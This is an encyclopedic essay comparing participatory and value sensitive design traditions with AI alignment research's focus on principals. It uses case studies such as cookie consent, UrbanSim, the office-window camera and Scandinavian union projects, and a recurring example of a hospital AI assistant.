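# Participatory and multistakeholder AI research outside the alignment community

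## The research communities and the question of whom AI should serve

Participatory AI research treats the people a computer system affects as having a claim on its design. It is multistakeholder when those people fall into several groups that want different things. The work comes from four traditions: participatory design, value sensitive design, research on fairness and accountability, and participatory machine learning. All four developed largely outside the AI alignment community, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals or values people intend. Alignment researchers have mostly asked how to get a system to do what somebody wants, while researchers in the participatory traditions have mostly asked who that somebody is and how much say everyone else gets.

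A medical records system can affect people who don't use it. A hospital buys the system, doctors and nurses enter and read the records, and insurers use its output to settle claims. Patients may never touch it, yet it holds information they told only one doctor. Friedman, Kahn and Borning used this example in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 overview of their method. They wrote that designers had often built such systems with insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind, and had given too little thought to patients and their privacy. Van der Ploeg (2003), in *Positioning the Patient*, had already found that the move to computerised records was going ahead without enough attention to how the systems might affect patients.

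Suppose the hospital now adds an AI assistant that drafts notes and summarises the record. Whom should the assistant serve if the hospital wants notes that support higher bills, the doctor wants to be home by six, and the patient wants the summary for the eye clinic to leave out an old psychiatric diagnosis?

### One principal, or an average of many

Alignment researchers took the word "principal" from economics, where a principal hires an agent to act for them. In AI, the principal is the person or body whose goals a system should serve. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with an operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

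Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, meant this definition to describe an AI's motives, not its skill. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes long summaries because it believes the doctor wants them, when she wants three lines. It is still aligned with her because it is trying to do what she wants. Learning more about her would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also consider whether asking her is worth an interruption, and it might misjudge that too. Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out which thing is right. He also called the definition extremely imprecise, since it was unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means.

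The definition doesn't specify who H is. If H is the hospital, an aligned assistant tries to produce the notes that the hospital wants, but the same definition describes a different assistant if H is the doctor or the patient. In this single-principal picture, the target is the intentions of one human, or of one averaged human, and other people count to the extent that the principal cares about them. Some alignment researchers have used the word "aligned" more broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that took up the problem early, applied it to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. That usage can include the patient's interests, but it doesn't settle who decides what counts as beneficial.

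The averaged human enters through a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. The developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks a person, the rater, to pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that score highly. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

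P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. There is one r for all the raters. Suppose that 100 people compare two summaries of a patient's record. Seventy are clinicians who prefer summary A, which includes the psychiatric diagnosis, and thirty are patients who prefer summary B, which omits it. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and training pushes the assistant towards summaries like A for everybody. The thirty patients have made the margin smaller. Their being patients has dropped out of the calculation.

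Developers no longer rely on raters alone. Anthropic also trains its AI model Claude against a written "constitution". Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own answers during training. This shifts some of the raters' influence to whoever writes the document.

The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), also has more than one principal. The three kinds are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, although users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. Claude should also weigh the interests of third parties, but they do not give it instructions. When Claude translates for someone, for example, that person is a principal and the other person in the conversation is not. In a negotiation,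 Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

Under this scheme, the hospital would be the operator, the doctor the user and the patient a third party. Askell and colleagues write about giving weight to "different stakeholders in an interaction", but the patient in the waiting room is not part of the interaction. The single-principal picture is therefore too simple to describe a commercial AI model in 2026, but its distinction between people who instruct the system and people whom the system only affects still applies.

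Who counts as a user, and who is only affected, depends on the design. If the hospital opened the assistant to patients, they would become users, and the doctor would become someone whose notes they read. Sweden made a similar change with ordinary records by giving patients access to them. *Electronic Health Records Are More Than a Work Tool* (2019) compared interviews with physicians to a survey of patients. It classed patients as direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, and physicians as indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. Patients had welcomed the service, which health professionals had heavily criticised.

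### Where the participatory traditions came from

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions, starting with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, on the computer systems that employers were bringing into workplaces. Management chose the systems that workers had to use. The researchers held that some conflicts of interest within an organisation are real, and that better analysis or more communication will not resolve them. One of their later projects, Florence, helped nurses gain a say in hospital computing. The field has its own venue, the Participatory Design Conference.

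Value sensitive design came out of research on human-computer interaction in the United States in the 1990s. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning set up a laboratory for it at the University of Washington in 1999. Other researchers had studied privacy, trust and informed consent separately, and Friedman and colleagues saw a need for a single framework for any value a design affects. They took techniques from participatory design but extended its scope beyond the workplace to the home, commerce and public life, and beyond democratic values to all values, especially moral ones. Researchers in value sensitive design publish mainly on human-computer interaction and the ethics of technology. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017, *Foundations and Trends in Human-Computer Interaction*) collects fourteen of the field's methods.

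Fairness and accountability research started inside machine learning. In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The NeurIPS announcement discussed a White House report from that year that warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The organisers asked which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and whether there are practical ways to test an existing classifier against a policy. For example, a hospital might check whether software that picks patients for extra care overlooks more sick people in one group than in another. The subject was older than the workshop, since Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had published on bias in computer systems in 1996.

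The workshops grew into a conference, FAT*, which ACM FAccT (2018) announced for 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The organisers expected over 450 people and wanted lawyers and social scientists to attend as well as computer scientists. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and, as ACM FAccT records, took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. It remains the field's main venue.

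Participatory machine learning had a name by July 2020, when *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* (Kulynych, Madras and colleagues, 2020) brought its researchers together at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers argued that a system's designers have far more power than the people it classifies, who often cannot contest a decision. They also criticised fairness research for often favouring centralised solutions that gave designers and operators even more power. For example, a hospital that audits its own software for bias still decides alone what the software is for.

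The workshop invited methods for combining people's preferences, involving communities in design, auditing systems, and contesting their outputs without the operator's cooperation. Two contributed papers dealt with medicine, one with patient triage during the COVID-19 pandemic and the other with matching kidney donors to patients. Similar work also appears at FAccT and at human-computer interaction conferences. Two years after the workshop, *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac et al., 2022) described participatory approaches to AI as "gaining momentum".

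### The dates side by side

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Christiano and other researchers, turned the worry into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check.

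| Date | Participatory traditions | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Scandinavian researchers and unions begin participatory design | |
| 1990s | Friedman and Kahn develop value sensitive design | |
| 2014 | First fairness and accountability workshop | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2018 | First FAT* conference (February) | Christiano's definition of alignment (April) |
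| 2020 | Participatory machine learning workshop at ICML | |
| 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first constitution |
| 2026 | | Anthropic publishes a new constitution |

Participatory design is about forty years older than Bostrom's book, and value sensitive design is about twenty years older. Fairness research, however, took shape in the same years as alignment research, often around the same machine learning conferences. Christiano, for example, published his definition six weeks after the first FAT* meeting closed. Participatory machine learning is younger than both. The claim that alignment researchers ignored an established literature is therefore better supported for the design traditions than for the machine learning ones.

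### Four labels that overlap

Researchers use the labels "AI safety", "alignment", "AI ethics" and "participatory traditions" inconsistently, which affects any measurement of the distance between these communities. An engineer who tests whether an outsider can trick the hospital's assistant into leaking records is working on AI safety, the wide field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, but not on alignment. A researcher who checks whether the assistant hides its own mistakes from the doctor is working on alignment, which is part of safety. Someone who measures whether it underrates the illness of Black patients is doing AI ethics, the label that studies of publication patterns give to research on fairness, accountability and present harms. That person also belongs to the participatory traditions, which include fairness research. A designer who spends a winter working out with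 nurses and patients what the record should contain belongs to them too, although a count of AI ethics papers may miss the designer's work.

Despite their separate labels, these communities share some ideas, researchers and funders. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) linked fairness research to technical AI safety, acknowledged earlier work on participatory design, and called for "social value alignment", meaning alignment with the many values that groups of people hold. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind co-wrote both that paper and *Power to the People?*, the latter with Birhane and colleagues. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which was also a major funder of alignment research, helped pay for the 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning.

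Most of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". Roytburg and Miller use it in their abstract for a goal that safety and ethics researchers share, and later for one technical programme within safety, alongside interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control (methods that constrain a model's harmful behaviour). They write that in the ethics tradition, alignment means asking whose values and interests a system's objective represents. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher can therefore both say they work on alignment but have read almost none of the same work.

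Roytburg and Miller's "ethics" category covers fairness research well but hardly covers the two design traditions. They sorted papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by vocabulary, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and had a language model screen the matches. The twelve include FAccT but not the Participatory Design Conference or CHI, the large conference on human-computer interaction where the Swedish records study appeared. The category also misses some participatory machine learning. ICML is on the list, but the 2020 workshop published no proceedings, so a paper that appeared only there is not in the data.

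## Stakeholders and values in value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, one of the two design traditions that Roytburg and Miller's count mostly misses, gives designers a procedure for working out whom a system affects and what those people care about. In their 2006 overview, Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes anything somebody cares about, whether or not it deserves to be called a value. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. In practice they focus on values with ethical import, and they list thirteen that often come up in system design, including privacy, trust, autonomy, informed consent and accountability. Their 2017 survey of methods includes this focus in the definition itself, where a value is what is important to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and ...".

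The 2006 overview defines direct stakeholders as people and organisations that interact with a system or its output, so the term covers more than users in the usual sense. An insurance clerk who settles claims from a hospital's printed records is a direct stakeholder, even if she never opens the records system. Everyone else the system affects is an indirect stakeholder. Both terms describe roles, so a nurse who becomes a patient in her own hospital is a direct stakeholder as a nurse and an indirect one as a patient. Neither term indicates how much power someone has, since a worker on an assembly line may use a system all day and have no control over it.

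### The three investigations

Value sensitive design assumes that a technology makes some values easier to realise and others harder, but that its effects also depend on how people use it. For example, a shared calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold each other to account but makes privacy difficult. Designers can therefore influence which values a technology supports, but they can't guarantee that people will realise them. They carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

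The conceptual investigation is mostly analysis. The team lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, notes how each group might benefit or be harmed, and matches each benefit or harm to a value. It then defines the main values precisely enough to study them, and the choice of definition can change the project. Some engineers call a system trustworthy if it performs as expected. Friedman and colleagues treat trust as a relation between people, in which one person is vulnerable to another and believes the other could harm them but would not. A hospital using the engineers' definition would check its AI assistant for mistakes. If it used Friedman and colleagues' definition, it would also have to find out whether patients trust the people who read the summaries.

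In the empirical investigation, the team studies stakeholders through interviews, surveys, experiments or records of what people do. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. In their hypothetical example, an older person dislikes the idea of a video system at home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has company, which saves them worrying, but she doesn't want them to know who it is. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, and it's not their business. A questionnaire that recorded only her opposition would have missed that she could accept a system that showed she had company without identifying the visitor.

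The technical investigation studies the technology itself. The team may examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or design a new system to support one. For example, a video link between offices can show a blurred picture, which lets colleagues see that someone is at their desk without showing what the person is doing. A sharper picture gives colleagues more information but the person less privacy, so whoever sets the blur decides how to balance the two, perhaps without noticing.

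Friedman and colleagues want designers to move back and forth between the investigations, so that a finding in one can change the others, including the original definitions.

### Consent to cookies

Friedman's browser project with Edward Felten and others is an example of this. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. A Federal Trade Commission report in 2000 found that 59% of websites collecting identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

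The team first drew on the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for protecting human research subjects, to define online consent by five criteria. Disclosure means giving people accurate information about the benefits and harms they might reasonably expect, and comprehension means they interpret it correctly. Consent must also be voluntary, without anyone controlling or coercing the person, and the person must be competent to give it. Agreement requires a clear chance to accept or decline, and a way to withdraw later.

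The team used these criteria to review five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Over that period, the browsers made cookies more visible and offered more ways to refuse them. But in 1999 they still gave users no information about the harms or benefits of a particular cookie, and they still accepted every cookie by default. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies, which are set by a company other than the one running the site, had to decline them one at a time.

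The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Each new cookie produced a coloured entry in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click on an entry to read about that cookie and manage it, or ignore it and carry on reading.

Early versions supported consent but were hard to use. In testing, the team found that a browser could meet all five criteria and still defeat their purpose. People who are constantly asked about trivial risks become numb to the questions, and may not pay attention when a risk is serious. If the questions are annoying enough, people click yes or no by rote. The team therefore added minimal distraction as a sixth criterion. The test results thus changed the concept of informed consent, as empirical results are supposed to do in value sensitive design.

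This case was easy in one respect, because the project had a single central value and focused on one group, the browser's users.

### The camera over the fountain

The office-window study involved two groups with different interests. The researchers wanted to know whether a screen could give people who work in windowless rooms some of the benefits of a view. They mounted a high-definition camera on a university building, overlooking a plaza with a fountain, and covered the window of an office below with a 50-inch screen showing the same view live.

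In preliminary results, people looked at the screen as often as others looked at the real window. But when people looked for 30 seconds or longer, the real window helped them recover from mild stress more than the screen did. Friedman and colleagues concluded that a digital view is a poor substitute for a real one but might still help where no window is possible.

The people crossing the plaza got none of this benefit and did not know they were on the screen. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) treated them as the main indirect stakeholders. Staff at a card table in the plaza surveyed 750 of them, explaining that the camera was running and that faces were recognisable. Staff asked whether the display violated people's privacy and whether it would be all right in seven different places.

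| Answer | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display violates my privacy | 22% | 27% | 17% |
| I find the display troubling | 23% | 31% | 17% |
| Not all right in a nearby office with a window | 24% | 28% | 19% |
| Not all right in one apartment half a mile away | 47% | 59% | 37% |
| Not all right in millions of homes worldwide | 43% | 54% | 33% |

Whether the video was shown off campus mattered more to people than how many would see it. Slightly more people objected to showing it in a single nearby apartment than in millions of homes. Of those who saw a violation of privacy, 72% wanted a law against such displays, and 36% thought that even a large sign announcing the camera would not solve the problem.

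How many people objected depends on the question. Only 22% said yes when the survey mentioned privacy directly, but Kahn put the share with some concern at 55% in *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006), a University of Washington press release about the study. That fits the answers about the seven places, since 45% of respondents accepted all seven. Designers could quote either figure, depending on whether they wanted to keep the camera, and still be reporting what the stakeholders said.

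The researchers also interviewed 120 people: 30 passers-by and 90 people in the office, of whom 30 were watching the screen. Women were about equally concerned whether they were watching or being watched, while men worried less when they were watching. None of the 15 men at the screen objected to showing the plaza in millions of homes, compared with 40% of the 15 men interviewed outside. Among women, 47% at the screen and 50% outside objected. The groups were small, but the difference between the two groups of men across the seven places was statistically significant.

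If the team had studied only the office workers, as an ordinary user study would, it would have underestimated how much men outside minded the camera. This is good evidence for treating indirect stakeholders as a separate group, but weaker evidence that the method gives them influence. The team asked the passers-by about a camera that was already running, and their answers led to a recommendation that future designers consider how differently men and women might see the harms.

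### UrbanSim and its two kinds of value

UrbanSim is a computer simulation of a city. Paul Waddell, Borning and their colleagues developed it to help planners and residents predict what a new railway, motorway or tax would do to an area over twenty years or more. By the time of the 2006 overview, they had applied it to the regions around Eugene, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston. Some of its stakeholders want walkable neighbourhoods or open space, while others want room for business, quick commutes, property rights or less government.

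The designers responded by separating two kinds of value. The explicitly supported values, which they deliberately built in, were fairness, accountability and democracy. Fairness meant that the simulation should not discriminate against any group or favour one form of transport or policy. Accountability meant that people should be able to check whether the simulation reflected their values and judge how far to believe it. Democracy meant supporting public debate about planning. Stakeholder values matter to some of the people affected but not necessarily to all, and the designers decided that the system should neither favour nor rule out any set of them in advance. *About VSD*, on the method's website, now adds a category for the designers' personal values.

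The separation affected the engineering. Users compare possible futures through indicators, which are measurements such as the acres of countryside built over each year or the ratio of car trips to bus trips. The simulation has to divide the city into much smaller areas to show how walkable a neighbourhood would be than it needs for cars. Without this finer division, people who care about walking would have had no indicator to support their case, and the software would have unintentionally favoured drivers. The designers also published the code and their bug reports. They tested the model by starting it with 1980 data for the area around Eugene and comparing its predictions for 1994 with what had happened there.

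Later the team let outside organisations present their own views in the system. In *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, Friedman, Borning and colleagues describe recruiting an environmental group, a county government programme and an association of estate agents. Each got its own pages to explain which indicators matter and how to read them. The environmental group, for example, chose two measures of urban sprawl. A separate section held technical descriptions of the indicators, much as an American voter's pamphlet separates the official summary of a proposal from the arguments for and against. The team described involving the organisations in this way as turning indirect stakeholders into direct ones.

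Friedman and colleagues considered it impractical to design the whole simulation jointly with everyone affected. Compared with an equal partner, an organisation had more control over its own pages but less over which indicators the team built next. In practice, the team drafted all three sets of pages, and only one organisation then edited its own.

The simulation also limited what the organisations could say. The county tracked land use, economics, affordable housing, transport and the environment, but when it wrote its pages, UrbanSim had usable indicators only for land use. A system that doesn't measure affordable housing can't be neutral about it. Friedman and colleagues don't claim perfect neutrality, and they note that even the official titles of ballot proposals are challenged in court. Their claim that designers can usefully separate description from advocacy is more modest and more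 convincing.

### Hard cases

The choice of indirect stakeholders looked obvious in the office-window study, but Friedman and colleagues admitted that everyone could qualify, including future generations. For a chatbot that anyone can use, that is almost literally true. The 2006 overview's rule of thumb is to prioritize groups that the system affects strongly and large groups that it affects somewhat. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues add that designers should justify leaving a group out as well as including one.

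This rule makes the problem manageable but doesn't solve it. Suppose the hospital's AI assistant saves every taxpayer in the region a few pounds but seriously embarrasses forty patients. Both groups qualify for priority, and the rule doesn't rank them. Designers must also judge how strongly the system affects each group, usually before speaking to either. Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, objected that the method had no explicit procedure for identifying stakeholders legitimately. The later demand for written reasons helps, because outsiders can at least dispute them.

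Some affected people can't take part. Young children may not understand the system, and many of those who will live with a city's new railway haven't been born. For people with limited capacities, the 2006 overview recommends representatives from the affected group where possible and advocates otherwise. But it doesn't explain how to choose an advocate, or how anyone would find out if the advocate was wrong. Unlike passers-by in a plaza, people born in 2050 can't correct someone who misunderstands them now. An advocate is still better than nobody, provided the designers describe the result as an informed guess about these people's interests and not as their opinion.

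The broad definition of a value includes stakeholders' values that other people find wrong. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* holds that some values have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, and uses slavery as an example. A designer who follows this position may record that a stakeholder wants something and still refuse to build it.

The UrbanSim designers' commitment to fairness settles little in ordinary cases, because it constrains how the software treats users but not what those users may want. One of UrbanSim's indicators measures how far poor households live apart from richer ones. A resident who wants mixed neighbourhoods can use it to find the plan that reduces segregation, and a resident who wants poor families kept at a distance can use it to find the plan that increases segregation. Serving both residents is defensible for a tool that informs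 a public debate, because other people can see the argument and answer it. It would be much harder to defend in a system that acted directly on the second resident's wishes.

### What projects did in practice

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) gives the best count of what researchers have done. Winkler and Spiekermann searched for papers published between 1996 and 2016 and were able to read 219. Of these, 106 carried out none of the three investigations. Most of the others analysed particular values, proposed a technique or suggested extending the method. Only 17 papers, about 8%, developed a technology using all three.

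Winkler and Spiekermann did not directly count how many of the 17 projects involved stakeholders, but all 17 included some empirical work. Ten used interviews, surveys or both, and the other seven used formats such as focus groups, prototypes and co-design workshops. One of those seven relied on content analysis, which doesn't require speaking to anybody. Most of the projects probably heard from stakeholders at some point, but readers often can't tell which stakeholders. Only three papers described a reproducible way of identifying them, and one of the three used a brainstorming session. Seven papers reported participants' demographics.

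Stakeholders were also less involved in choosing technical features. In 11 projects, the researchers reviewed existing technology and relied mostly on their own knowledge to match features to values, although some also used customer reviews, rankings or interviews. Only four teams reported going back and forth between investigations, as the cookie team had done. Some teams may have done more than they reported, and the review covers academic papers, not company practice. Even so, the full method was rare in the value sensitive design literature, and there is little evidence that it gave affected people a sustained role.

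### Whose list of values?

The 2006 overview maintains that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. It gives the example of Inuit families, whose conventions protect privacy even in an igloo with no separate rooms. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that designers who start with a list of important values tend to find those values. As Yetim recounts, they argued that projects had refined systems around preconceived values instead of discovering what mattered to the people in a given place. They wanted fieldwork to come first, and in three of their own studies they used photographs to get people talking about their values.

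Yetim replied that the founders call their list incomplete and let designers begin with any of the three investigations. Both points are true, but the evidence from practice supports Le Dantec. Winkler and Spiekermann found that 16 of the 17 full projects began with the conceptual investigation. Yetim had cited one project as an example of starting with the technology, but they classified it as starting with the conceptual investigation.

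Borning, who helped found the method, joined the critics in 2012. He and Michael Muller warned that people who believe in universal values have sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values, with a duty to impose them on others. They recommended letting each research team take its own position on whether values are universal. They also wanted researchers to state who had drawn up each list of values, and to give more space in published studies to participants' own words and the researchers' backgrounds. They wanted to keep the lists, which can remind a hurried designer of something the interviews missed.

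The founders have since moved some way towards this view. The 2017 survey, which Borning co-wrote, leaves universal values out of its summary of the method's main ideas and stresses culture and context. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023), in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?*, argue that the values the method promotes still don't represent people worldwide. The office-window team repeated its survey in Stockholm and found a similar pattern, but Sweden and the United States are both rich Western countries, so the result doesn't refute their argument.

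Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, asked eight Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks and interviewed them before and after. From the diaries and interviews, they identified four values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. Serenity is close to the "calmness" on the 2006 list, but the other three aren't on it. The researchers then drew up four imaginary AI systems to assist with prayer and showed them to 21 Korean Christians. Many felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, particularly when it guided them too much.

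Kwon and colleagues concluded that not using AI can be a legitimate design choice. A team that started from the standard list of values might well have designed a private, accountable prayer assistant and never learned that some believers didn't want one. The lead author also follows Borning and Muller's advice about researchers' backgrounds, explaining that he is Catholic and has limited experience of communal religious life in Korea. The study was exploratory and had few participants, and nobody has yet used any of the four systems to pray.

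Discovering values locally doesn't solve every problem. *Values as Hypotheses* argues that the usual approach of identifying values and then applying them fails because the same value can help in one part of a design and do harm in another. For example, confidentiality protects a patient who doesn't want the eye clinic to know about an old psychiatric diagnosis, but it could endanger her in an emergency if the doctor choosing a drug needed to know about her psychiatric treatment. The designers would have to try the value out in both situations, because neither a longer list of values nor a better interview that only established how much she values confidentiality would help.

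### Settling conflicts

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between them. This often works. The Mozilla sidebar, for example, informed users about cookies without interrupting them. When one value does exclude another, the overview recommends considerable discussion among the stakeholders but gives no guidance on what to do if they still disagree.

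Researchers later developed a more definite technique, called value dams and flows. Designers first remove any option that more than a set percentage of stakeholders dislike (the dams). From what remains, they favour the options that many people like (the flows). They remove the disliked options first because a few determined opponents can stop an organisation from adopting a system that everyone else is happy with.

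Suppose a hospital asks 100 people about its AI assistant's summaries. Sixty like always including old psychiatric diagnoses, but 30 strongly dislike it. Another 25 strongly dislike always leaving them out. Including them only with the patient's permission appeals to 45 people, and 8 strongly dislike it. If the hospital rejects any design that more than 20% of people strongly dislike, only asking permission survives. The 30 objectors would only have narrowed the margin in a reward model, but here they can block a design. At a threshold of 35%, all three designs survive, so the hospital picks the most popular one and always includes the diagnoses. At 5%, none survive. The dispute about privacy becomes a dispute about the threshold, which the designers normally set.

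Yetim argues that no technique can fill this gap without an ethical theory to justify it. He proposes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is justified only if the people it affects have been able to test it in argument with each other. A majority's support or a designer's own conscience is not enough. The UrbanSim team had already drawn on Habermas to think about the legitimacy of its simulation, but had not applied the theory to conflicts between values. Yetim's proposal would at least require designers to defend their threshold to the 30 objectors. But it faces the same hard cases, because everyone affected, or someone who can speak for them, must take part in the argument.

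Of the 17 value sensitive design projects that Winkler and Spiekermann examined, seven explicitly recognised that values might conflict, and only one used a structured method, dams and flows, to deal with such conflicts.

### Power

A hospital's designers may discover that patients dislike how the AI assistant writes notes for billing, while the hospital, which is paying the designers, is happy with the bills. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, think value sensitive design offers too little help with such conflicts. They reviewed 18 approaches to ethics in design and classified each by how much freedom it assumes designers have. They placed value sensitive design in the highest category because it assumes that designers can identify the relevant values, give priority to the people most affected and build the results into the product. None of the 18 approaches fell into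 the lowest category, in which forces beyond the design team shape much of the work. Donia and Shaw worry that designers who overestimate their freedom will neglect the corporate and institutional arrangements that limit what they can build.

The 2006 overview acknowledges that values may conflict with money and power, but argues that the analysis can still produce an alternative. If a standards committee claims that only one protocol is reasonable, and that protocol threatens privacy, citizens and staff can use a worked-out design that protects privacy to argue against the claim. This reply is fair but limited. The patients would have a much better case if they could show the hospital a version of the assistant that handles billing without exposing their histories, but the hospital could still turn it down.

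Friedman and colleagues themselves refer readers to participatory design for techniques that make power more equal between groups.

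## Participation and how much power it gives

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with a system share in decisions about it. How much say they have varies widely, so it helps to ask which decisions they could change. Suppose the hospital invites twelve patients to discuss its AI assistant. They might be able to change the wording on a screen, the rule about old psychiatric diagnoses, or the decision to buy the assistant at all. The hospital could call any of these participation, but only the last would let the patients keep the assistant out.

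### What the Scandinavian unions won

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union resolved to oppose computer systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, describe what followed. Kristen Nygaard, research director at the Norwegian Computing Center, suggested that the union apply for public research money. The committee handling the application met on the premises of the employers' organisation, which tried to move the project to an institute it was more comfortable with. The union refused, and work began in January 1971. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called the project the first major research project in Norway that a trade union had conducted without employers.

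The researchers planned to study production-planning systems, but Nygaard saw that shop stewards had little use for the reports and might never read them. That autumn the project team redefined results as actions by the national or local union that gave members more influence over data processing at work. A report counted only if it led to such an action. The researchers wrote a textbook for shop stewards, and union members at four companies investigated their own workplaces. Members at Kongsberg, for example, evaluated a new control system.

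The unions mainly won procedural rights. In 1974 Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control its tyre production, and the local union asked Nygaard for help. The company and the union signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using data systems. A national agreement followed in 1975. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that it let unions appoint "data shop stewards" to deal with new systems. From 1977 the Working Environment Act required every employer in Norway to inform workers about planning and control systems, train them, and involve them in the design. The University of Oslo's slides *Participatory Design* (2022) trace section 4-2 of the current Act to these agreements.

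Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, also from 1977, obliged employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes. If the talks failed, the employer decided, so a union could argue about a computer system and sometimes delay it, but the Act gave it no power to refuse one. Prime Minister Olof Palme called the Act the country's greatest reform since universal suffrage, but Ehn reports that many union members were disappointed.

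Having a say in which systems employers bought was of limited use to workers if vendors sold only systems they disliked. So in 1981 the Nordic graphic workers' unions and a group of researchers started UTOPIA, a project to design their own technology for laying out newspaper pages. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the print workers, so the team built mock-ups, including wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer. The workers could then show how they would do a job instead of explaining it.

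The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* installed a pilot version, but management refused to adopt the new organisation of work that the designers had planned to go with it, as Kraft and Bansler (1992) recount in *The Collective Resource Approach*. The journalists' union also opposed the reorganisation. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, criticise the project for leaving out the women who typed up journalists' copy. The new technology affected them too, but the project worked on behalf of the graphic workers, and its proposed work agreements showed little sign of the typists' interests.

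Kraft and Bansler concluded that the union approach had not much affected daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Local unions were short of time and knowledge, and often became involved after management had made the important decisions. Bødker, Ehn and other UTOPIA researchers partly agreed in their 2000 retrospective, *Co-operative Design*. They credited the union projects with contributing to important laws and agreements, but admitted that the work itself did not become more rewarding at the time. They wrote that it did later, in the direction workers had proposed in the early 1980s, once top management supported the change.

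### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *Ladder of Citizen Participation* defined participation as citizen power and ranked its forms by how far citizens could determine the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a United States programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | Citizen power |
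| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the deciding votes | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with officials and make trade-offs | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but need not act on them | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain plans, usually with no channel for a reply | Tokenism |
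| 2. Therapy | Officials try to correct the citizens' attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put citizens on committees to win their support | Nonparticipation |

Her examples show how easily officials could stage participation. In New Haven, they wrote a funding proposal, called 300 residents to a meeting and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. The director told them this was participation in planning. In Providence, elected residents spent an hour discussing six playgrounds for small children, four planned for the white part of the neighbourhood and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical explanation that most residents did not understand. The group endorsed the plan, although the budget allowed a fairer one.

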